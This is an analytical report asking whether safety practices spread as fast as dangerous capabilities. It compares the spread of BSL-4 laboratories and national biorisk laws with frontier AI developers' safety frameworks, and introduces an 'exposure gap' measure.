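# Do safety practices spread as fast as frontier AI capabilities proliferate?

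## What would it mean for safety to keep pace?

Maximum-containment laboratories handle the deadliest known pathogens, such as the viruses that cause Ebola, Lassa fever and smallpox. Few existed in the 1970s. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023) lists 51 in operation, with more on the way. The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems also begin with a few organisations and reach others later. In both fields, a newcomer can acquire a dangerous capability well before it adopts the precautions that the first organisations developed. Judging whether safety keeps pace means comparing how fast capabilities and precautions spread, which requires some terms from each field and a way to count who has each.

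### Biosafety levels and risk groups

A biosafety level (BSL) is a combination of laboratory practices, protective equipment and building design. There are four levels, and each adds precautions to the one below. Risk groups, of which there are also four, classify the pathogens themselves by how ill they make people, how easily they spread and whether medicine can prevent or treat the disease.

| Number | Biosafety level: the work and the laboratory | Risk group: the pathogen |
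|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic good practice, for agents that do not make healthy adults ill | Little or no risk to anyone |
| 2 | Added precautions, for agents of moderate risk | Disease is rarely serious, and prevention or treatment is often available |
| 3 | Separate rooms, double-door entry, inward airflow and filtered air, for agents that can kill when inhaled | Disease is serious or lethal, but treatment may exist; high risk to the individual, low risk to the community |
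| 4 | Full-body suits with their own air supply, or sealed cabinets, for life-threatening agents that usually have no treatment | Disease is serious or lethal and treatment usually does not exist; high risk to both |

*Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the biosafety level should be based on an assessment of the particular procedure. A risk group 3 pathogen therefore doesn't automatically belong in a BSL-3 laboratory, though people often assume it does because the numbers match. The World Health Organization (WHO) gives the example of COVID-19. People run rapid tests for the virus outside any laboratory, while staff who isolate the live virus need much heavier protection because the risk is much greater. The skill of the staff matters as well, as WHO noted in a draft of its current manual.

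That manual, WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition*, was published in 2020 and prioritizes risk assessment over fixed levels. The four levels are still in everyday use, and maximum-containment laboratories are still called "BSL-4" nearly everywhere, but their physical requirements and working practices differ from country to country.

### Accidents, theft and risky knowledge

Biosafety is the set of measures against accidental infection or release, such as installing better wastewater pipes and maintaining them well. In 2007, investigators linked an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease among British livestock to a damaged wastewater pipe at a high-containment site.

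Biosecurity measures are meant to prevent theft, diversion or deliberate release, as in the 2001 anthrax letters, when someone posted spores to targets in the United States. Some lapses involve both biosafety and biosecurity. In 2014 staff found old vials, some containing smallpox virus, in an unsecured storeroom on a US government research campus. Garbuglia and colleagues class this as a biosafety failure, but someone could also have stolen the vials.

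Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results could also help someone cause harm. Scientists who reconstructed the 1918 pandemic influenza virus could learn why it was so deadly, but they also brought back a virus that had vanished from circulation. Locks and air filters do little to prevent misuse of the results, because people can share the published method without the virus. Biorisk management is the usual name for handling dual-use concerns together with biosafety and biosecurity.

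The 1918 work also shows that a safety label can imply more protection than the evidence supports. According to King's College London, researchers have done such work in "BSL-3+" laboratories, which are BSL-3 laboratories with extra precautions. No international guidance defines "BSL-3+", and little or no research shows that the extra precautions are adequate.

### The matching terms in AI

A frontier AI developer is a company or institute that trains general-purpose models at or near the highest current capability. General-purpose models can do many kinds of tasks. A later developer is one that reaches a given capability after another developer has. The same company can be the first to reach one capability and a later developer for another.

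An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Some of the strongest protections against misuse are filters, account checks and monitoring on the developer's servers, so a person who runs a downloaded copy can leave them all out.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing for severe risks and on the safeguards that apply once a model reaches a set level of capability. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these frameworks as mostly voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law.

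In September 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published one of the first such frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), "modeled loosely" on the US biosafety levels. ASL-1 was for models that plainly could not cause a catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 covered the leading models of the day, which showed early signs of dangerous capability but were too unreliable to help much with, for example, a biological weapon. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed some ability to act autonomously. Anthropic left ASL-4 to be defined later.

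It had to, because the biosafety analogy fails here. Scientists can study the pathogens that need BSL-4, but the company was writing precautions for models beyond the frontier, which did not exist yet. The ASL scale also carried over the old confusion between risk groups and biosafety levels. "ASL-3" officially meant a set of safeguards, but people also used "an ASL-3 model" to mean a model capable enough to need them. A revision in October 2024 confined the term to the safeguards.

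The current policy has moved further from its model. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, keeps the levels only as names for the protections on existing models. For future capabilities, the company now finds a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low. WHO made a similar change in 2020, moving from set levels towards case-by-case assessment. There are good reasons for the change in both fields, but it makes the spread of safety harder to measure. An outsider can date the installation of a listed control, but somebody has to judge when an argument became good enough, and Anthropic concedes that developers may differ widely on what counts as good.

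### The exposure gap

Suppose the first developer, the leader, reaches a dangerous capability at month 0 and adopts the matching safeguard d months later. A later developer is C months behind the leader in reaching the capability and S months behind in adopting the safeguard. C is the capability lag, and S is the practice lag.

The later developer therefore has the capability from month C and the safeguard from month d + S. The time between those two dates is its exposure gap, E:

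**E = d + S − C**

In a hypothetical case, the leader adopts the safeguard on the day it reaches the capability, the later developer is four months behind on capability, and the safeguard takes a year to spread.

| Month | Event | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The leader reaches the capability | start |
| 0 | The leader adopts the safeguard | d = 0 |
| 4 | The later developer reaches the capability | C = 4 |
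| 12 | The later developer adopts the safeguard | d + S = 12 |

The exposure gap is 0 + 12 − 4 = 8 months. If the later developer catches up in two months instead of four, and the safeguard still takes twelve months to spread, the gap grows to ten months. Each month cut from the capability lag adds a month to the exposure gap. Safety can therefore fall behind because the capability has become easier to imitate, even if no one has become slower or more careless about safety.

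A negative result means that the safeguard was in place before the capability arrived. Safety practices spread at least as fast as capabilities when S is no larger than C, but a later developer can still be exposed. If the leader took six months to adopt the safeguard and both lags are four months, the later developer is exposed for six months, as the leader was. If the leader instead has its safeguard ready six months early (d = −6), the safeguard can take up to six months longer than the capability to spread without leaving the later developer exposed.

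Some newcomers never adopt the practice, so S has no value and the gap has no end. An observer can record only how long the gap has lasted so far, which in the invented case is at least 20 months by month 24. Leaving such cases out makes safeguards appear to spread much faster than they do. If two developers have gaps of two and four months and a third never adopts the safeguard, the average of three months describes only the two that adopted it. A laboratory without the safeguard can still end its exposure by closing, unless it has released an open-weight model, because it cannot recall the copies.

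Treating the three quantities as independent is a simplification. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises that if only it has a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress), it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead, though it may still choose to pause. A short capability lag may therefore do harm in two ways, by giving the later developer less time and by weakening the leader's reason to wait. In the 2023 version, Anthropic committed to pause whenever its models outran its safeguards, whether or not it had a lead, which amounts to a promise to keep d at zero or below.

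We also need to settle what counts as "having" a capability. Anthropic distinguished the risks of possessing a powerful model, which someone might steal, from the risks of letting people use it. Protection against theft has to be ready when the model is trained, while filters on users' requests can wait until release. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), still described a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. Pausing release can hold d at zero for misuse by customers, but it does much less to prevent theft of a model already on the company's computers.

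Even with the definition fixed, it can be hard to date when a model crosses a capability threshold. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models had clearly approached some of its thresholds, but its tests could not show whether they had crossed them, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. Several other companies were in a similar position in 2025. Containment laboratories are easier to date because each building opens in a known year, but the containment is largely built in. Other practices, such as training, inspection and national law, can still lag.

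### Paper, practice and outside checks

"Adopting" a safeguard can mean three different things, and the gap depends heavily on which one an observer counts.

The first is a rule on paper. One example is the main US biosafety manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes with the National Institutes of Health. More than 200 specialists contributed to it, but it is advice. Its editors state that they did not intend it as a regulatory document, though some users treat it as one.

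The next step is for people to carry out the practice, which written rules alone don't ensure. In 2014, even workers at the CDC, which publishes the manual, failed to inactivate anthrax bacteria properly. The same year, one of its influenza laboratories contaminated a mild bird flu strain with the highly dangerous H5N1 strain and sent the culture to another institution.

The third stage is a check by outsiders. The receiving laboratory, at the US Department of Agriculture, discovered the H5N1, though more by luck than oversight. Formal schemes try to make outside checks routine. Garbuglia and colleagues distinguish certification, which shows that a facility or process meets set requirements, from accreditation, which formally recognises that an organisation is competent to do its work, including certifying others.

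Anthropic's levels went through the same stages at different times. Anthropic published the rule for ASL-3 in September 2023 and activated the safeguards in May 2025, 20 months later. The rule applied only once a model needed the protection, so the safeguards were not overdue for all of that time. But Anthropic carried out even the early, easier parts of the policy imperfectly. After the first year, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Assessing its own work, the company judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. Outside checking came last. When the third version of the policy appeared in February 2026, no current model yet required external review of its risk report, although trials had begun. By November, Amodei wrote, independent evaluators were working inside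 the company.

Each stage has its own date, so each has its own exposure gap. Suppose the invented developer that reached the capability in month 4 publishes a rule in month 12, follows it from month 18 and lets outsiders check it from month 30. Its gap is 8 months on paper, 14 in practice and 26 if only a checked safeguard counts. The lag S must also compare the same stage for both developers, because comparing a newcomer's published policy with a leader's working safeguard would make the newcomer look quicker than it is. Published policies are by far the easiest of the three to count, and they give the smallest gap.

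## How fast did maximum-containment laboratories spread?

Before 1990 the United States had two BSL-4 laboratories, one run by the Army at Fort Detrick in Maryland and the other by the CDC in Atlanta. *Oversight Without Obstruction* (Manuel, 2008) lists three more by 2000: a university laboratory in Georgia, a government one at the National Institutes of Health and a private one in San Antonio. Rhodes (2007) counted another ten since 2001 in *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories*, testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal audit agency.

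| Owner | Before 1990 | 1990–2000 | 2001–2007 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Universities | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| State government | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Private | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 2 | 3 | 10 | 15 |

The ten include laboratories under construction and at least one that was only planned. GAO's *Biosafety Laboratories* (2008) covered security at "the Nation's Five BSL-4 Laboratories", ten fewer than the year before. Peters (2018), in *The global proliferation of high-containment biological laboratories*, could find no explanation for the drop, but the 2008 report probably covered only laboratories that were already operating. Peters also cites two outside lists. One has 11 laboratories, including four due for completion in 2008, and the other has 12, including three under construction and two unconfirmed. Each list has seven laboratories once the unfinished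 and unconfirmed ones are removed. The United States therefore probably had five to seven working BSL-4 laboratories in the late 2000s, and the often-quoted figure of 15 was a forecast.

Rhodes's team surveyed 12 federal agencies and found that none was responsible for tracking the total number of laboratories.

### The worldwide count

The best-documented international figures come from Global BioLabs, a mapping project that Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Gregory Koblentz of George Mason University started in 2021. Their *Fifty-nine labs around world handle the deadliest pathogens* (2021) counted 59 BSL-4 laboratories in 23 countries, including those under construction or planned. George Mason University's *Continuing to Track the Labs that Handle the Most Dangerous Pathogens* (2022) put the total at 67 by September 2022. By the start of 2023, the total was 69 in 27 countries,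 with 51 operating.

The regional figures from King's College London show how different the working laboratories and the planned ones are.

| Region, early 2023 | Operating | Under construction | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| North America | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Asia | 9 | 0 | 11 |
| Oceania | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Africa | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| South America | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| World | 51 | 3 | 15 |

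Asia had fewer than a fifth of the working laboratories but nearly three-quarters of the planned ones. Popular Science's *Regardless of COVID-19's origins, experts say it's time to tighten up biosecurity* reports 13 Asian laboratories on the 2021 map, so seven of the ten added to the list by 2023 were in Asia.

The number of working laboratories has grown more slowly than headlines suggest. Medical Brief's *More than 100 labs studying deadly viruses, mapping project finds* (2023) describes the 51 in operation as roughly double the number a decade earlier, or two to three openings a year. The full list, which includes planned laboratories, grew by ten in under two years, but a government can add to it just by announcing a project. Medical Brief also places the 51 laboratories in 27 countries, but that count includes countries that had only plans.

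Some planned laboratories are never built, such as the BSL-4 laboratory that India's Rajiv Gandhi Center proposed in 2020, according to Brewminate, a history website. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), which relies on the Global BioLabs map, lists working BSL-4 laboratories in 19 countries and Taiwan, and four more countries that are planning or building them. The total of 24 places is three fewer than in 2023, either because some projects have lapsed or because the mapmakers have revised their entries.

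King's College London left some laboratories off its growth curve because it did not know when they started work. The number of laboratories is also a poor guide to how much work they do, because they vary widely in size. Of the 46 whose size the project could determine, 22 had less floor space than a singles tennis court and only nine exceeded 1,000 square metres.

### What set off each wave

The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people and killed five. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, a large US research funder, then concluded that the country had too little high-containment space to develop drugs and vaccines against such an attack. Congress and the administration paid for more, especially at universities. The funding also attracted applicants who wanted a laboratory for other reasons. In *Biodefense gold rush raising concerns as labs rapidly increase*, the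 arms-control specialist Alan Pearson describes institutions that saw high containment "as a marker that they are a cutting-edge research facility".

The 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus, gave governments in Asia and elsewhere a public-health reason to build maximum-containment laboratories. Morse (2025), in *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity*, also lists Ebola, Zika, bird flu and other outbreaks as causes. Public-health motives are hard to separate from defence against biological attack, because a laboratory that can identify a natural Ebola case can also help prepare for a deliberate release of the virus, and officials seeking funds had good reason to mention both.

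COVID-19 started the third wave. By early 2023, nine countries had announced 12 new BSL-4 laboratories since the pandemic began, and these would be the first for five of those countries. India planned four, in addition to its existing two. RSIS's *fastFacts Biosecurity 2024* (2024), a briefing from a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that governments in Southeast Asia said their purpose was to fight infectious disease.

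Judging by who owns the laboratories, public health has probably mattered more than defence overall. Of the 66 laboratories whose owners King's College London could identify, 41 were government public-health laboratories, 13 were mainly for defence, ten belonged to universities and two were private. Military laboratories are the most likely to be missing from a list compiled from public information, so the defence share may be somewhat higher, but a few hidden sites would not make it larger than the public-health share.

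High costs have limited the number of maximum-containment laboratories. The Australian animal health laboratory in Geelong cost 200 million Australian dollars in 1985, or about 350 million US dollars today (Zoppè, 2022, *High-level biocontainment laboratories*). Most of that money bought space at lower containment levels, and the site has only 100 square metres of BSL-4 laboratory besides its BSL-4 animal rooms. Running costs can reach 10 million dollars a year, and Zoppè notes that builders often fail to anticipate them. The abandoned Indian project was much cheaper to build, at about 11.7 million dollars, but would have cost half that amount each year to run.

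### Laboratories built with foreign help

A country without the expertise to design a containment laboratory can get help from one that has it, but the process can still take years. France helped China build its first BSL-4 laboratory, at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which opened more than a decade after the two governments agreed to cooperate in 2004.

By 2015 China was itself a donor. Garbuglia and colleagues recount that it helped Sierra Leone build its first fixed BSL-3 laboratory during the Ebola epidemic. They also describe a project that the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Department of Defense, began with Kazakhstan in 2010, which included a laboratory for monitoring pathogens in risk groups 3 and 4. A pathogen's risk group is often confused with a laboratory's biosafety level, and the project did not give Kazakhstan a BSL-4 laboratory. *Mapping Biosafety Level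 3 Laboratories by Publications*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the agency's work with other countries as establishing BSL-2 and BSL-3 laboratories, and Kazakhstan's BSL-4 laboratory was still only a plan in 2023.

Garbuglia and colleagues also state that Kyrgyzstan established a BSL-4 laboratory with Canadian money and technical support. This is doubtful, because CSET describes laboratories in Kyrgyzstan as BSL-3 and says they are for diagnosing and tracking tuberculosis, which does not require BSL-4. Until someone confirms the claim, Kyrgyzstan does not belong among the countries with maximum containment. Such mistakes are easy to make, because even specialists can be unsure of a foreign-funded laboratory's level. For example, a country-by-country table in the National Academies' *Developing Norms for the Provision of Biological Laboratories in Low-Resource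 Contexts* (2019) lists Armenia's level as "BSL-2?".

### The wider spread of BSL-3

BSL-3 laboratories are far more common. In 2018 Peters, an infection-control researcher in Geneva, set out to build a database of all high-containment laboratories, meaning BSL-3 and BSL-4 together. She found 86 states that had or were building them, and more than 3,204 laboratories in total. The United States had over 1,600, about half. Eight countries that once ran biological weapons programmes, including the United States, had at least 2,595, or roughly four-fifths. Peters does not take this as evidence of current weapons work. The same equipment is used for vaccine research, and Sweden has many laboratories but has never had a biological weapons programme.

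Peters's main finding is that most states with the means to build high-containment laboratories do so. She compared her list with a stock-market index that sorts economies by stage of development, and all 24 developed and 23 emerging economies had at least one such laboratory. Close to 40 of the 86 states had openly described recent construction. She acknowledges that her list is incomplete and that a correlation with wealth does not prove that wealth is the cause.

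The finding is mostly about BSL-3 laboratories. BSL-4 laboratories make up only a percent or two of Peters's total, and they have spread much less widely. If every state that could afford a BSL-4 laboratory had built one, far more than 20 countries would have them. Peters mentions, for example, that Ireland has no plans for one. Her rule fits BSL-3 laboratories well, because they cost less and hospitals need them for diagnosis, but for BSL-4 it would be safer to say that many rich states have chosen not to build one.

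Estimates of how many countries have BSL-3 laboratories vary even more than the BSL-4 figures. CSET searched published papers and identified 57 countries. That method misses laboratories that diagnose patients and rarely publish. It also favours the United States, where federal grants often require researchers to publish their findings and describe their methods and safety measures (*The Role of BSL-3 Laboratories in Pandemic Preparedness*). *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 (BSL-3) and BSL-4 Laboratories for Public Health Threats Reduction* (Muluneh, Moa and colleagues, 2025) reported 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries. In their summary of that study, Garbuglia and colleagues put the US share at 47.1 percent, or about 1,650 laboratories, close to Peters's figure seven years earlier.

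The Muluneh count has only a tenth more laboratories than Peters's total but nearly three-quarters more countries. Some of those countries surely built their first BSL-3 laboratory between the two counts. But a more thorough search of countries with only one or two laboratories would produce the same pattern and probably accounts for a good part of the difference.

### BSL-3+

Some laboratories fall between BSL-3 and BSL-4, in a category they largely define for themselves. King's College London located 57 that describe themselves as "BSL-3+" or "BSL-3 enhanced", of which 55 were operating. Europe had 21 of the 57 and North America 19. Researchers in these laboratories study highly pathogenic bird flu more often than any other pathogen, and some have done experiments to make potential pandemic pathogens more virulent or transmissible.

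The meaning of the plus sign varies between guidelines. It may mean that staff shower on the way out, that filters clean the exhaust air, that a system decontaminates liquid waste, or just that staff have had extra training. Two laboratories with the same label can therefore have different protection.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, are also meant to declare their BSL-4 laboratories each year, but not their BSL-3+ laboratories. An institution that wants to do riskier work can add precautions of its own choosing to a BSL-3 laboratory and avoid both the expense of BSL-4 and the declaration. Nobody has shown how often that is the motive, but universities own a larger share of the BSL-3+ laboratories (25 of 57) than of the BSL-4 laboratories with known owners (ten of 66).

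### Why the BSL-4 counts range from 43 to 110

Muluneh and colleagues also counted 110 BSL-4 laboratories in 34 countries, compared with the Global BioLabs total of 69 two years earlier. The difference almost certainly does not reflect rapid growth. The 69 already included every planned laboratory that Global BioLabs knew of, so real growth to 110 would require 41 more that nobody had announced by early 2023. Those laboratories would also have had to be built very quickly. When the US government planned a large BSL-4 site for animal diseases in 2008, it expected construction alone to take about four years.

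The European figures make growth even harder to believe. Garbuglia and colleagues report that 46 percent of the 110 laboratories, about 51, were in WHO's European Region. Global BioLabs had found 26 in Europe, with just one under construction and one planned. WHO defines its region more broadly, including Central Asia, but that adds only Kazakhstan's planned laboratory and perhaps a few others.

A looser definition would explain the gap better. Adding the 55 working BSL-3+ laboratories to the 51 working BSL-4 laboratories gives a total of 106, with 45 in Europe, and both numbers are close to Muluneh's. The resemblance may be a coincidence, and Garbuglia and colleagues do not give the study's criteria, but a change of definition alone could produce most of the apparent growth.

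Researchers can disagree about which laboratories to count. King's College London used the criteria in WHO's manual, but national rules differ. The United States has a separate category for laboratories for large farm animals, BSL-3Ag, which GAO said in 2009 has almost all the features of BSL-4. Zoppè points out that many sites contain two or more independent units, which one researcher may count as one laboratory and another as several. Some lower-level laboratories need only a few changes to reach high containment, and the smallest BSL-4 laboratories fit on a truck. For years, Japan ran laboratories with BSL-4 facilities at a lower level because the public objected. Whether to include those depends on whether the list is meant to count buildings or dangerous work.

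The lowest figure, 43, comes from WHO. Garbuglia and colleagues cite it without a date or explanation. It could be an older count, or one limited to operating laboratories that governments had acknowledged. There is no international registry to check it or the other totals against.

The Global BioLabs count of 51 working laboratories in early 2023 is the most reliable figure available for dating the spread of maximum-containment laboratories. The Global BioLabs team published its definition, separated working laboratories from planned ones, contacted laboratories directly and had outside experts review the data. GAO's 2026 tally of countries is more recent, but it draws on the Global BioLabs map and so is not independent confirmation.

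## Did national oversight keep up with the laboratories?

King's College London, which counted the world's BSL-4 laboratories, also checked whether countries had laws to govern them. In 2023 it published scorecards for 27 countries that had a BSL-4 laboratory or planned one. Each scorecard has 41 metrics worth 48 points in total. Most metrics are yes-or-no questions, such as whether national rules require laboratories to train staff or report incidents.

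| Part | Metrics | Points | Main ways to earn points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety | 18 | 20 | A national law, an oversight body, a list of dangerous pathogens and 12 required practices |
| Biosecurity | 18 | 18 | The same for security, such as vetting staff, guarding pathogens and controlling exports |
| Dual-use research | 5 | 10 | A national law (4 points) and a public body or funder that reviews risky projects (up to 3 points) |

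Countries earn points only for public, statutory measures, so even good guidance earns nothing. The exceptions are up to eight points for things like having a biosafety association, joining international groups and professional self-regulation.

The scores therefore describe written rules. In his testimony to Congress, *Biosafety and Risky Research*, Koblentz (2023) warned that the scores do not show how rigorously a country applies its laws or whether laboratories comply. They also miss any stricter rules set by provinces or individual laboratories.

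| Number of countries scoring | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety | 21 | 2 | 4 |
| Biosecurity | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Dual-use research | 1 | 2 | 24 |
| Overall | 7 | 15 | 5 |

Canada was the only country to score high on dual-use research, with nine points out of ten. The United Kingdom and the United States came next with five each. In 22 of the 27 countries, neither a national body nor a research funder reviewed such work.

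The biosecurity result is less clear-cut. Hungary, Russia and Sweden each fell one point short of the lowest "high" score, so a slightly lower threshold would have put 15 countries in the top band instead of 12. But only 11 countries required protection for sensitive information and computer systems, and only two required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a dangerous pathogen.

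Older concerns seem to have led to more laws. Biosafety began as protection for laboratory workers, and policymakers took up biosecurity and dual-use research later. A country can therefore have a long-established biosafety law but no law on dual-use research.

These figures need some care. Garbuglia and colleagues give Australia and Canada 18 out of 20 for biosafety, but both had full marks. The list of 27 countries also has at least one possible omission, Argentina. RAND's *The Pandemic Accord's Dangerous Blind Spot* (2025) includes a photograph from September 2023 of what its caption calls Latin America's first BSL-4 laboratory, in Buenos Aires.

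### Law and guidance give different answers

A country can have detailed guidance and almost no binding law. In 2026, GAO counted both guidance and binding laws when it compared the United States with ten other members of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the European and African Unions. GAO drew ten components of good practice from US guidance and looked for similar language in the other members' documents.

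India had similar language for all ten, fully for seven and partly for three. Japan had it for none, yet scored 38 out of 48 points on the scorecards, compared with 11 for India.

Both results can be right. India's five biosafety points came from a pathogen list, protection for whistleblowers, a biosafety association and international activity. India earned none for the 12 required practices, because its detailed instructions are mostly guidance. Japan has rules for especially dangerous pathogens and for genetically modified organisms, but GAO found no national document that covered all pathogens. Japan's zero therefore exaggerates the gap in its rules for BSL-4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens.

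GAO made a separate comparison for high-risk pathogens and research, for which the United States adds precautions under nine of the ten components. Canada's documents matched seven of the nine, and Australia's and China's each matched six. India's partly matched five. GAO cautioned that some governments may keep such documents secret. It also did not examine enforcement, so neither comparison shows what happens inside a laboratory.

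### Are newcomers laxer?

In King's College London's *Boom in labs handling dangerous pathogens not matched by biosafety and biosecurity* (2023), Lentzos said that many of the countries expanding their laboratories in Asia "score poorly on biorisk management". Koblentz made a similar point about countries building their first laboratory. If newcomers are generally laxer, the seven countries with only planned or unfinished BSL-4 laboratories in early 2023 should score below the 20 that already had a working one.

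| Country without a working BSL-4 laboratory | Biosafety (of 20) | Biosecurity (of 18) | Dual-use (of 10) | Overall (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 18 | 13 | 0 | 31 |
| Spain | 18 | 13 | 0 | 31 |
| Kazakhstan | 16 | 13 | 1 | 30 |
| Brazil | 18 | 9 | 1 | 28 |
| Philippines | 7 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The seven newcomers have an average overall score of 19.9 (139 ÷ 7), almost ten points below the 29.5 average (590 ÷ 20) of the 20 established countries.

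Three of the seven newcomers, Saudi Arabia, Côte d'Ivoire and the Philippines, have very little law, which pulls down the newcomers' average. The other four are close to the established average. The two groups have similar medians, or middle scores, at 28 for newcomers and 29.5 for established countries. Two established countries also score very low, India with 11 and Gabon with 4. Without the low scorers in either group, the average is 30.0 for the four remaining newcomers and 31.9 for the 18 remaining established countries.

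A larger share of newcomers still scored low overall, three of the seven compared with two of the 20 established countries. With groups this small, chance could explain the difference. If the five low scores were assigned to the 27 countries at random, at least three would go to newcomers about 9 percent of the time.

Countries with experience can also score poorly. Switzerland and Italy have working laboratories but scored only 24 and 26. Each earned six points for biosecurity, compared with Kazakhstan's 13, and neither had a national biosecurity law. Kazakhstan scored 30 overall, more than ten countries with established laboratories. Switzerland may lose points because its cantons set some rules, although Canada and Australia are also federations and scored 46 and 40.

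Lentzos's warning about Asia has more support when counting laboratories than when counting countries. Three of the eight Asian countries with new BSL-4 projects scored below 30, but they planned six of the 11 new laboratories. India planned four, and the Philippines and Saudi Arabia planned one each. Because India is an established country, concern about weak law should extend to established countries that are expanding as well as newcomers.

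King's College London also concluded that the building boom had not so far brought stronger oversight. The scorecards alone cannot show this, because they cover a single date. A country that scored 11 points in 2023 might have scored two a decade earlier, or the same 11.

### Good government and biorisk law

King's College London then compared the biorisk scores with how well governed and how stable each country is. It ranked the 27 countries on governance and on stability, using existing indexes of corruption, political freedom, terrorism and similar matters, and averaged the two rankings. The average ranking had a correlation of 0.61 with the biorisk scores, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring 0.61 gives about 0.37, so the average ranking statistically accounts for a little over a third of the variation in scores.

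Much of this correlation comes from the five lowest scorers, all of which rank in the lower half for governance and stability. Without them, the correlation falls to about 0.35. Removing the lowest scorers would weaken almost any correlation, but the drop suggests that the overall quality of government is a poor guide to the differences in score among the other 22 countries. Russia ranks lowest for governance and stability combined, yet it scored 27 for biorisk management, three points more than Switzerland, which ranks near the top.

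The correlation does not show that good government causes better biorisk law. Wealth could improve both, since a rich state can afford competent regulators and stable public services. The researchers also used the Global Health Security Index, which rates how well countries are prepared for epidemics, to help choose their metrics, and the same index feeds into the stability ranking. Some of the correlation may therefore come from measuring similar things twice. And because the data come from only one date, they cannot show whether governments improved before they passed the laws.

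The locations of the new laboratories are still a reason to worry. Ten of the 18 laboratories planned or under construction were in countries in the lower half for governance, compared with 12 of the 51 working ones. The contrast remains when India is left out, at six of 14 compared with ten of 49. Weak governance might matter most after a law passes, when someone has to inspect the laboratories and punish violations.

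### Which came first, the law or the laboratory?

Dates give a more direct test than scores. The exposure gap on paper is the year of a country's first binding law minus the year its first BSL-4 laboratory began work, so it is negative if the law came first. The table counts only laws that bind laboratories because they hold or work with dangerous pathogens, not narrower rules on importing or shipping them.

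| Country | First BSL-4 laboratory at work | First binding law | Exposure gap on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1978 or earlier | 2002 | At least 24 years |
| Canada | 1999 | 2009 | 10 years |
| India | 2012 or earlier | None credited by early 2023 | At least 11 years, still open |
| Japan | 2015 (built in 1981) | 2006 | −9 years |
| China | 2018 | 2004 | −14 years |
| Singapore | Not open by early 2023 | 2005 | −18 years or lower |

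The two pioneers in the table, the United States and Canada, worked without such a law for years. China, Japan and Singapore had one before they began BSL-4 work. In this small group, the latecomers usually had stronger formal safeguards than the pioneers had at the same stage, with India as the exception.

One reason is that the laws came close together, while the laboratories opened over more than four decades. All five laws date from 2002 to 2009, after the anthrax letters, and all but the American law also came after the SARS outbreak. Because BSL-4 work spread slowly, a country that began it after 2009 was likely to have a law already.

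Before adopting their rules, China and Singapore had also learned from accidents at a lower biosafety level, when SARS virus escaped from BSL-3 laboratories in both countries. Garbuglia and colleagues write that China's 2004 regulations set out supervision, procedures for handling pathogens and legal responsibility for violations. These rules came early for BSL-4 laboratories but late for the BSL-3 laboratories where the accidents had already happened.

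The results depend on what counts as a law and what counts as a laboratory's opening. The United States passed a law on transfers of dangerous pathogens in 1996, and counting it would cut the US gap to 18 years. Canada had import rules in 1994, and counting those would put its law five years before its laboratory instead of ten years after. India has had binding rules on hazardous and genetically engineered microorganisms since 1989, but King's College London did not credit it with a national biosafety law. If those rules count, India's law also came before its laboratory. Japan's gap would become 25 years if measured from when the laboratory building was finished, but Japan did not use it for BSL-4 work for decades.

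The six countries with well-documented dates are not a random sample and probably make the record look better than it is. Like India, Gabon has a working BSL-4 laboratory but no national biosafety law by the scorecard's standard, so its exposure gap is also open. Côte d'Ivoire and Saudi Arabia lack such a law too, and their gaps will begin when their laboratories open unless they pass one first.

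Koblentz told Congress in 2023 that there was still time to do so. That was probably still true in early 2026, when GAO counted 20 places with working BSL-4 laboratories, the same number as three years earlier. Kazakhstan has already passed a biosafety law, so it should start with a rule in place.

### Weaker rules at BSL-3

Oversight looks much worse in the larger group of countries with BSL-3 laboratories. Garbuglia and colleagues, citing the survey by Muluneh and colleagues, report that 91.6 percent of these countries lack guidelines for dual-use research of concern, meaning research whose results someone could most directly misuse to cause serious harm. If the figure covers all 149 countries in the survey, only about a dozen have guidelines. Guidelines need not be binding, so this is an easier standard to meet than the one in the scorecards, but most of these countries still do not meet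 it.

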